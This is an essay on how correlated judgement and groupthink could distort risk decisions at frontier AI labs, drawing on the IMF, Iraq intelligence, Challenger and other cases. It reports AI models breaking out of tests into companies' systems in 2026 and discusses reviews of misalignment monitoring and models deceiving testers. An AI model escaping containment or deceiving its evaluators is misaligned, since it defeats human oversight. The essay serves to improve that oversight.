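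Suppose 100 employees all privately think their lab should slow down. One will say so regardless of what the others do, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. When the first person speaks, the other 99 follow one by one. Now suppose the employee who needed one example needs two instead. The first person speaks and nobody follows, although nobody's opinion about slowing down has changed. So the relative quiet before September did not show that staff were content, and the sudden run of warnings did not show that many had changed their minds.

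Some may also have changed their minds after seeing one another's answers, as people do. On 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 percent. Hubinger had given the same round figure a day or two earlier, but for the next decade. They may have reached it separately, or Balesni may have adopted a figure already in circulation, so it would be a mistake to count the two posts as fully independent estimates.

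People who think the alarm is exaggerated can therefore make the same argument as people who think lab staff are too calm. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim preposterous and blames the atmosphere of the labs for it. Shared evidence is a good rival explanation for the alarm, because staff at several labs had learned that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real companies' systems. Some outsiders were worried too. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the United Nations' human rights chief, Volker Türk, called that same week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. But outsiders had also heard the labs' warnings, so their concern is only weak confirmation.

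The events of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that lab staff are uniformly confident. They fit better with a narrower worry, that an organisation can contain many opinions but consider few of them when it makes decisions. Suppose 40 percent of a lab's staff think a model is too dangerous to release, and five people make the decision. If the lab chose those five at random, the chance that at least one would object is 92 percent. If its leaders instead choose from a circle of trusted colleagues, only 10 percent of whom object, the chance falls to 41 percent. This can happen without anyone silencing dissent, and a survey of the staff would still find 40 percent opposed.

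## What happened in other organisations whose experts thought alike?

Some staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to countries in difficulty, saw parts of the danger before the 2008 financial crisis. In August 2005 the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned central bankers that changes in finance might have made a catastrophic meltdown more likely. Yet from 2004 to 2007 the IMF mainly expressed confidence in large financial institutions, and it played down the risks of housing booms.

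### The IMF before 2008

In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office attributed the Fund's failure to warn of the crisis partly to groupthink among "a cohesive group of macroeconomists". Most of them believed that market discipline and self-regulation would keep banks out of serious trouble, and that advanced economies were unlikely to have a crisis. The models they respected most represented money and asset markets only crudely. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, a commentary on the evaluation, adds that the economists had similar backgrounds.

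The best evidence that these assumptions mattered is that the staff had enough data but, according to the Independent Evaluation Office, ignored or misread much of it, including figures on household debt and credit growth. In April 2008 they estimated the financial sector's losses without any new access to data. They had also warned about some emerging economies on the basis of much less information. Since the same organisation could recognise danger in poorer countries, a general weakness in its economists' training can't fully explain the failure, which came more from their beliefs about rich countries.

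But some staff stayed silent out of fear rather than because they shared the prevailing view. Several senior staff felt that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and others doubted that managers would support them against a large member country. Departments also kept to themselves. In one survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that monitor individual countries seldom or never used the Fund's own report on global financial stability, which had described some of the risks. Frequent staff changes also discouraged criticism, because newcomers were still learning about a country and felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first visit.

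The wider economics profession had many of the same blind spots, so hiring a more varied set of economists might not have helped much. But economists with similar training at the Bank for International Settlements had warned for years about credit and asset prices. IMF staff said in their official reply (IMF, 2011) that they had mentioned many of the vulnerabilities in Britain and the United States but misjudged how much these mattered to the whole system. The evaluators acknowledged that their ranking of the causes was subjective. They had also interviewed people who already knew the outcome, and hindsight makes it easy to blame groupthink.

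### The 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, searchers found no active programmes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on more than 200 interviews and concluded that the agencies had suffered from groupthink.

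The committee had good evidence of a shared presumption. Headquarters told its officers to find out where Iraq kept its weapons, but not whether it had any. Analysts tended to treat sources who denied the programmes as liars or ignorant, and sources who confirmed them as valuable. When United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 and found nothing at a suspected biological weapons plant, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. Officials rushed the estimate and did not send it to outside experts. The vice chairman of the body that produced it told the committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

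An estimate can become almost impossible to correct when analysts believe the other side is hiding evidence. Suppose two analysts are each 90 percent sure that Iraq has active programmes, and inspectors then find nothing. If the first analyst thought inspectors would find traces of a real programme 60 percent of the time, that analyst should drop to 78 percent. If the second thought Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would find traces only 10 percent of the time, that analyst can remain 89 percent sure.

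The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had studied the failure for the government, rejected the committee's diagnosis of groupthink. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010), he argues that groupthink happens in small, tightly knit groups, whereas much of the work on Iraq came from individuals working alone or from large groups whose members kept changing. Agencies also disagreed about some of the evidence. The Department of Energy disputed the claim that some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, and Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq's small drones were meant to carry biological weapons.

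Jervis thought the analysts had believed in the weapons mainly because it was the most plausible conclusion. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, had hidden programmes before, and was obstructing inspectors at the risk of being overthrown. The truth was much stranger, as he apparently wanted Iran and his domestic enemies to keep fearing weapons he no longer had. Some of his scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid of his anger. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it. The committee partly agreed, calling the suspicion that Iraq had kept its old weapons reasonable, but it objected that the agencies had presented their judgments as facts.

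Jervis also pointed out that other countries' intelligence services apparently believed in the programmes too, even where governments opposed the war. This agreement and the American analysts' refusal to endorse the White House's claims about a close link between Iraq and al-Qaeda are good evidence against the popular theory that the analysts simply gave in to political pressure. Jervis did suspect, though, that the approach of war discouraged them from reconsidering once the inspectors started finding nothing. The agreement between services is weaker evidence that their conclusion was sound, because they had all relied on the same United Nations inspectors until 1998, and the most important reports on biological weapons came from one fabricator, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled. With so much shared information, their agreement was closer to a single judgment than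 to several independent ones. American analysts also overestimated how many sources they had, because the description of a single source could vary from one report to the next.

The agencies' internal disagreements helped less than they might have. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Jervis suspects that its analysts relied on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, because a technical fault kept them from receiving a cable that discredited those reports. Each group could doubt the evidence it knew best and still accept the overall conclusion because of evidence it knew less well.

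Some disagree that small groups were irrelevant. The American Interest's *The Wrong Stuff* (2005) blames small-group dynamics for part of the error, in its account of how Secretary of State Colin Powell prepared his speech to the United Nations. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that a presidential commission found "'groupthink' on an international scale" among Western services, but groupthink in this broad sense means little more than that many people made the same mistake.

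### How good is the evidence for groupthink?

Irving Janis's own theory was narrower. He studied disasters such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and contrasted them with successes such as the Marshall Plan. He concluded that cohesive groups tend to suppress doubts and consider too few options, especially when they are isolated, under stress and led by someone who has already stated a preference. The theory predicts that making a group more cohesive under these conditions will make its decisions worse.

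Experiments have only partly supported this prediction. Matie Flowers (1977) varied both the leader's style and how well the members knew one another. Groups whose leaders encouraged open discussion proposed more solutions, but cohesion made no difference. In a similar experiment, Carrie Leana (1985) found that members of cohesive groups withheld less information than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. Marlene Turner and colleagues (1992) did find that cohesive groups made poorer decisions when they felt threatened. When Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) pooled the available studies, cohesion tended to harm decisions if it was based on liking and to improve them if it was based on commitment to the task.

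Historical tests have had similar results. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had people code historians' accounts of famous decisions, including Janis's cases. The groups that Janis considered victims of groupthink looked different from the others, but faulty procedures and organisation predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not.

The experiments don't refute Janis, because students who have just met are a poor substitute for colleagues who have worked together for years. But the experiments do leave the most famous part of his theory, the claim that closeness is dangerous, with the least support. The case studies can't make up for this, because most of them start from a failure. Jervis suspects that successful judgements involve just as much agreement and mutual reinforcement as failed ones, but commissions investigate only the failures.

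Psychologists have much better evidence for a more ordinary problem, which is that groups mostly discuss what all their members already know. Suppose everyone on a five-person committee knows the same three facts in favour of option A, and each member also knows a different fact in favour of option B. Together they know enough to choose B, but they mostly discuss the three shared facts and choose A. Li Lu and colleagues (2012) reviewed 65 studies of such problems and found that groups whose facts were divided this way were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts. This can happen even among strangers and without any pressure to conform. The IMF's neglect of its own report on financial stability looks more like this than like groupthink.

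### Mortgage managers and their own homes

The IMF and the intelligence agencies made their mistakes on other people's behalf, so those mistakes don't show whether the experts sincerely believed what they said. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong found a way to test the sincerity of Wall Street bankers. Banks had bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and many people assume the bankers knew house prices would crash but kept going for the bonuses. Bankers who knew that would at least have avoided buying expensive houses for themselves.

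For *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong picked 400 mid-level managers from the registration list of a large securitisation conference held in early 2006. They used public records to trace every home the managers owned between 2000 and 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 equity analysts and 400 lawyers. The analysts worked for similar financial companies but did not cover housebuilders. The lawyers did not specialise in property and were matched to the managers by age and location. The table gives some of the results.

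| Measure | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes bought and moves to dearer homes, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Average price of homes bought in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Return on a model portfolio of homes and cash, 2000–2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |

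The managers showed no sign of expecting house prices to fall. They did not sell early, and they bought second homes and larger homes at least as eagerly as the others. After adjusting for age, Cheng and colleagues found that trading homes, rather than keeping the ones they owned in 2000, cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. On the same measure, managers who created and sold the securities did 6 points worse than those who bought them. This gap fits the debating experiments, in which people came to believe the case they had to argue, but optimists may also have been more likely to take jobs in sales.

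It is less certain that the managers were unusually optimistic. The gap in home buying between managers and analysts was statistically significant in 2005 but not in 2004 or 2006, and the gap between managers and lawyers was not significant in any of those years. The managers had also bought significantly more than the analysts in 2002, before what Cheng and colleagues count as the bubble. They may have bought more because their pay had risen faster. Their average income when they bought a home rose by 37 percent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 percent for the analysts.

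Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) questions the method, because some investors who expected the crash bought mansions anyway. A rich person may want a particular house enough to accept a loss on it. This objection is stronger for a few hedge-fund founders than for hundreds of vice presidents, whose homes are a large part of their wealth. Cheng and colleagues admit they could not see the managers' other investments, some of which might have offset the risk.

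The study suggests that most of these managers were not deliberately deceiving anyone, but it does not show why they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues say that bad incentives may have distorted the managers' beliefs, and that even a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. Their 2012 draft reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did, which suggests that some knowledgeable outsiders were more cautious. The published version leaves out this comparison, so it is weak evidence.

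### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint were too cold to work properly. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

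*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that managers followed the rules and that the mistake built up gradually. Before spending years in the archives, Vaughan had expected to find that managers under pressure to launch had broken the rules. In 1981, engineers first found an O-ring damaged by hot gas. They analysed the damage, calculated that the ring could survive worse, and judged the risk acceptable. They did the same when later flights brought more damage. Each decision was a small step from the one before and made the next easier to justify. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

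Hiring plays little part in this account. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, the engineers who argued hardest against the launch, shared a profession and an employer with colleagues who had approved earlier flights. The participants also shared a way of working in which an engineer needed numbers to stop a launch. A worried impression did not count, and Boisjoly could not prove that cold caused the damage. Groupthink does not fit well either, because the participants were in three different states and disagreed openly for hours.

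The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that managers had looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage only among the flights with damage. The data for all the flights were available, but nobody had put them together. O-rings suffered heat damage on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Jervis criticised the Iraq analysts for a similar habit of overlooking what did not happen.

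The commission put more weight than Vaughan did on the launch schedule and bad communication, and Thiokol had a commercial reason to please its customer. These explanations can all be partly true. A schedule makes people want to launch, and a long record of tolerated damage gives them an honest reason to think they safely can. People's jobs also affected what they believed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

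### Toxicologists and their employers

Later events showed that the IMF, the intelligence agencies, the mortgage managers and NASA had been wrong. Toxicologists, who judge whether chemicals are dangerous, often can't tell so clearly whether they were right, because a small rise in cancer decades later is hard to trace to one substance. This makes them more like people who estimate the risk from advanced AI.

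Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, surveyed American toxicologists and members of the public. The two groups' views differed greatly, but toxicologists' views also varied by whether they worked in industry, universities or government. Toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995), in *Intuitive toxicology II*, repeated the survey in Canada and again found that toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their employer, as well as with their gender and worldview. In Britain, the survey *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found that industry toxicologists viewed chemicals more favourably than academic ones did. British toxicologists were unsure whether animal studies were reliable, yet fairly confident that they could assess the risks to people accurately.

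Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and its waste. Those at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those at private laboratories, in federal organisations or in business consulting, even after allowing for their field of research. Life scientists were also more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers. Scientists may therefore acquire part of their view of a risk when they choose a field, years before they choose an employer.

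All these surveys questioned people only once, so they can't separate selection from influence. Frances Lynn's (1986) interviews with 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists offer one clue. Those in industry were more politically conservative than those in government and universities, and they favoured scientific assumptions that made a substance less likely to count as dangerous. A job in a chemical company probably doesn't create a person's whole political outlook, so some of the difference presumably existed before they were hired. But years among like-minded colleagues could have strengthened it.

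Shared evidence is a serious alternative explanation here too. Industry toxicologists see unpublished tests of their companies' products, many of which turn out to be safe, while academics can build careers only on chemicals that do something interesting. Both could generalise honestly from the chemicals they know and reach different conclusions. A difference in opinion between the two groups also doesn't show who is mistaken. If industry scientists rate a risk at 2 and academics rate it at 4, the true value could be 2, 4 or 10.

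### What carries over to AI labs

Leaders of frontier labs, unlike those of the IMF and the mortgage desks, often talk about catastrophe, so if a lab fails, it probably won't be because nobody there thought of the danger. Few people at the IMF imagined that the banking system could collapse, whereas Amodei and Hubinger have publicly put the probability of disaster at 10% or more.

NASA had also recognised the danger in advance. From 1982 it officially listed the booster joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, but managers signed a waiver that let the flights continue. They knew the danger was enormous and believed they could manage it. The evidence suggests that this combination of beliefs is common among senior lab staff, so the shuttle may be the most instructive of the five cases. A lab's public warnings don't protect it if its staff gradually get used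 to the events they warned about.

When a lab's model breaks out of a test, as several did in 2026, staff can stop, or they can explain the incident, fix the immediate cause and carry on, as the shuttle engineers did after each damaged O-ring. Fixing the cause is often right, and most engineering improves that way. Vaughan's account is a reason to watch whether a company relaxes its limits on acceptable results after a model exceeds them. Outsiders can check this for published limits, but not for informal ones.

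Labs also have fewer past failures to learn from. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before Challenger, and the IMF had seen decades of financial crises. But people can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. American intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons before the Gulf War of 1991, and Jervis thinks this made analysts too ready to see weapons in 2002. In AI, the wrong lesson could come from false alarms. OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, and little harm followed when the model came out. Researchers who remember this may discount the next warning, even if it concerns a far more capable system.

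Cheng and colleagues' method would be hard to apply to lab staff. A banker who expects house prices to fall can sell and rent instead, but no financial transaction can protect an employee against human extinction. Employees' personal finances would also be ambiguous evidence of their beliefs, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to save for retirement, and neither does someone who expects AI to make everyone rich.

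The IMF case may apply more to the people who oversee AI labs than to the labs themselves. IMF economists hesitated to contradict American and British officials, who had better access to banking data and many well-qualified economists of their own. Regulators and outside evaluators are in a similar position with the labs, which hold the strongest models and most of the evidence about them. People inside the labs often do know best, and it is natural for outsiders to assume so. But if outsiders partly copy a lab's judgement, their agreement adds little evidence that the judgement is correct.

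## What makes an organisation's judgements more independent?

The easiest way to keep colleagues from spreading one another's mistakes is to collect their estimates before they talk. Before a release meeting, each participant could write down a probability of serious harm and the main reason for it, and someone could circulate the answers without names. A founder's opinion then can't influence the first round, and the company keeps a record of how much people's estimates differed before discussion brought them closer.

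Collecting estimates privately can't remove an error that people already share. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers could use AI tools on a randomly chosen set of their tasks. Afterwards, the programmers thought AI had cut the time they needed by about 20 percent, but it had increased that time by 19 percent. Those tools are long obsolete, but the trial shows that people can privately misjudge even their own work in the same direction. METR cited its experience with such trials as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff could judge how close a model was to replacing a researcher.

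### Panels, markets and polls

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people learn from one another without the pressures of a meeting. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the method and found that Delphi panels were more accurate than an average of independent answers in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two. The panels also beat ordinary discussion groups in five of eight comparisons. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to experts judging a new danger.

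Discussion can also help if it takes place in separate groups. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of the answers agreed by only four groups was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first guesses. Members could correct one another within their group, and a group's mistake could not spread to the others. A lab could copy this by having several small panels review the same model without contact between panels.

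Markets and scored forecasts add a reward for being right. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities for 261 world events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But forecasts from teams were more accurate than market prices when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for miscalibration.

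These methods all work less well for forecasting catastrophe. A trader who correctly bets on human extinction will never collect, and no forecaster has a track record on extinction that could justify giving their estimate extra weight. Structured argument may not resolve disagreements about it either. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months, and their estimates of extinction risk from AI hardly converged. A lab could still run markets on questions that resolve within months, such as whether its next model will break out of a test. Those markets would probably still be somewhat biased, since Google's internal markets were too optimistic about Google.

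A badly designed staff poll can add a shared error. For Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, METR recommended including an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording and recording how long each person had used the model. Anthropic had followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. It said they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had read only summaries of the exchanges.

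One-sided follow-up can bias a result even if every correction is honest. Suppose eight of sixteen people misread a question, four in a way that overstates the model's ability and four in a way that understates it. If the company contacts only the first four, it removes the overestimates and leaves the underestimates. Anonymity would have prevented this, but it would also have kept Anthropic from clearing up real misunderstandings. The company could instead have sent all sixteen the same clarification and let them answer again in private.

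### Facts that never reach the meeting

Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) ran the first experiments on hidden profiles, problems in which the facts needed to find the best option are divided among a group's members. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every student had read all the information about the candidates, 83 percent of the groups chose the best one. When the researchers divided the best candidate's good points among the members, so that each saw only a few, about a quarter of the groups chose that candidate.

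The meta-analysis by Li Lu and colleagues covered 3,189 groups. The groups mentioned far more shared facts, meaning those every member already knew, than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. They made better decisions when more of the unshared facts were mentioned. It made no difference whether they talked in person or by computer, so moving a meeting to a chat channel probably won't help.

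Even if members shared all their information, almost half of such groups would still miss the best option, because people judge new information by how well it fits the choice they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) therefore argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that groups have to discuss and think more intensively and with less bias.

A model's release could easily involve a hidden profile. A security engineer might know that a monitor missed something last week, a training researcher that the model saw examples resembling the safety test, and a third colleague that it behaved oddly for one customer. Each fact looks minor, and everyone has read the same reassuring summary. Stasser and colleagues (1995) found that groups used more of their unshared information when all the members knew who was the expert on what. A chair could apply this by asking each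 person what they know that the others probably don't, before asking for anyone's verdict. But pooling information helps only if somebody in the room has the missing information.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

An organisation can appoint a devil's advocate, a member told to argue against the favoured plan. In the experiment *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. The paper recommends the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and warns that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. Charles Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis also favoured devil's advocacy, though it compared the technique with an expert's recommendation that nobody criticised.

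Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups in which one person really held a minority view with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to think of more solutions and more original ones. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to produce more arguments for the view they already held. They may have treated the exercise as a test their position had passed. These experiments measured people's thoughts and proposals more than the accuracy of their decisions, so they don't show how much sincere dissent would improve a forecast.

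Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about job candidates, a task in which members can identify the best candidate only by pooling what they know. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even if nobody had started with the right answer, because they discussed the evidence more thoroughly and with less bias. They did better still if one member favoured the best candidate from the start.

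This is a reason for frontier labs to include existing critics in decisions instead of asking a colleague to imitate them. After the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have little need to invent objections to a release. An appointed critic is more useful where people truly agree, though one who shares everyone's assumptions may object only to details.

### Hiring for different assumptions

If nobody on the staff holds an objection, the lab has to bring it in from elsewhere. Suzanne Bell and colleagues (2011) pooled many studies of work teams and found that variety in members' professional backgrounds was associated with slightly better performance. Feng Shi and colleagues (2019) found that Wikipedia articles with editors from both the left and the right were better than those with politically uniform editors, and that the mixed teams argued for longer. Both findings are correlations, and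 Wikipedia has strict rules for settling disputes, which many companies lack.

Katherine Phillips and colleagues (2009) had groups of fraternity and sorority members solve a murder mystery. Partway through, a newcomer from the same house or a different one joined each group. Groups that received an outsider were more often right but less confident, and they thought they had worked together less well. The outsiders' presence made the existing members examine their own disagreements more carefully, though the outsiders didn't contribute better ideas themselves. A manager who judged the groups by how smoothly they worked would therefore have preferred the less accurate ones.

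Varied hiring could also lead leaders to trust their staff less and speak to them less freely than Amodei does to Anthropic's. The lab would then gain viewpoints but lose shared evidence. Longer arguments are also a drawback when a lab fears that a rival will release first.

If a lab hires only a few people with unusual views, they may adopt their colleagues' views or leave. Recruiting from other professions might have a more lasting effect than recruiting for particular opinions about AI, because an engineer from the nuclear industry or an insurance actuary brings different habits of judging risk. But most people who think nobody should build these systems would refuse the job, so a lab that wants their judgement has to get it from outside.

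### What three outside judges add

Suppose 16 employees estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail. Each person's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10 percentage points, and the correlation between any two employees' errors is 0.3. The average of their estimates then has a typical error of 5.9 points, about the same as if they were 2.9 independent judges. Adding three more employees would reduce the error only to 5.8 points.

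The lab instead adds three outsiders. It can give all 19 people equal weight, or average each group separately and weight the two averages equally. The table shows the typical error of the combined estimate.

| The three outsiders | Equal weight for each judge | Half the weight for each group |
|---|---|---|
| As skilled as staff, with independent errors | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Less skilled (typical error of 15 points), with independent errors | 5.1 points | 5.2 points |
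| As skilled as staff, but correlated at 0.3 with staff and with each other | 5.8 points | 6.1 points |

If the outsiders are skilled and independent, giving each group half the weight makes the panel as informative as 5.9 independent judges, compared with 4.0 if every person counts equally. If the outsiders share the staff's assumptions, the same weighting makes the estimate slightly worse than the staff's average alone, because half the weight goes to three people who add almost nothing new.

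Group weighting helps more with a bias that affects all the staff. If hiring has made every employee's estimate 5 points too low and the outsiders have no such bias, the average is 4.2 points too low when each person gets an equal vote, and 2.5 points too low when each group gets half the weight.

The right weights depend on skills and correlations that nobody has measured for a frontier lab. A company could publish both averages instead of choosing weights to combine them. If the averages differed widely, readers would learn more from seeing both than from any single combined figure.

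### METR and Anthropic

Outside reviewers can find gaps in an organisation's argument as well as add their own estimates. In its February report, Anthropic treated the risk as low because its model could not fully automate research. METR pointed out in its review that AI could still speed up progress enormously, and perhaps dangerously, if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Asking more employees the original survey question would not have revealed this gap.

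METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August report shows why a reviewer's reasons matter as much as the verdict. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

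Anthropic and METR reached the same verdict, but counting verdicts alone would miss a difference in their reasons. Anthropic had also argued that a model was very unlikely to have severe misalignment running undetected through its behaviour. It based this partly on its experience with earlier models and its own alignment tests. METR's main reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable, while Anthropic's argument could seem as good as before. The two could then disagree about a later model even if neither changes its mind about alignment.

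The August report also includes a review by Claude. Claude can find gaps in the reasoning, but it is a poor substitute for an independent judge because Anthropic trained it and the report is about the danger of Claude models.

### How independent are the outsiders?

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Closer access should make METR's judgements more accurate, but it may also make METR's errors more like the staff's, since both groups will read the same test results and talk to the same people. Closer access is usually still worthwhile, because an outsider who knows too little adds mostly noise, but it makes other kinds of independence more important.

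Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but they could still share its outlook. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The essay argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and that METR also has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

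METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that these ties don't make it a rubber stamp. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, and it thought the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. But people can disagree about a conclusion and still share a premise that neither side thinks to question. If METR's staff learned to think about AI risk from the same books and forums as Anthropic's, their errors may be closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

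Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Reviewers from a consulting firm probably share less of the safety community's outlook, but they may know less about how a model could deceive its testers. That would put them nearer the middle row, where independence still helps but large weights don't. It also matters who can order a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report.

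Redaction creates a different problem, because readers have to trust the assessor's interpretation of evidence they can't see. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where redacted evidence had affected them. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster. That may be a sensible reason, but commentators who accept METR's conclusion, however many there are, add no further judgement of the evidence.

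Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Those scientists come from a different community, and a catastrophe would harm them too, but they would gain much less than lab employees from faster progress. They could also use the evidence to judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

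Where publication would be dangerous, partial disclosure might preserve some of these benefits. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for hazardous or commercially sensitive evidence. A second team could also examine the unredacted material and write down its conclusions before seeing METR's, which would apply the rule about private estimates to the reviewers.

### What companies promise about speaking up

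Companies' safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks, offer little protection to outside critics. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. A company may do better in practice than its written policy. METR, for example, has published harsh findings about Anthropic.

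The promises to employees vary much more. The table gives some of the scores for speaking up.

| Company | Score | What the framework offers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports of non-compliance, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerns the officer in charge |
| G42 (an Emirati AI company) | 90% | Anonymous reports and a promise to deal with them promptly |
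| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels for concerns, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government about imminent threats to public safety |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation |

Most of the other companies scored 10 percent or less. Anthropic was the only one to promise not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Its score mostly reflects the policy in force before a 2026 revision. The scores also measure only companies' written policies, so they can't show whether an employee who used one of these channels would suffer for it.

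Most of these channels are for reporting broken rules. An engineer can use them to report that a team skipped a required test, but an engineer who thinks the test is worthless has no violation to report. Correlated errors are usually like the second case, since staff may all be following a rule they wrongly believe is good enough.

To make its judgements more independent, a company needs a body whose job is to challenge decisions. Seven of the 12 companies assessed scored 10 percent or less on having one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence of a model's dangers and advises the company's leaders, scored 50 percent, partly because the leaders can also decide without it. A few companies mention asking employees what they believe. Nvidia's framework describes interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk, and xAI's raises the possibility of surveying employees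 about important future developments in AI.
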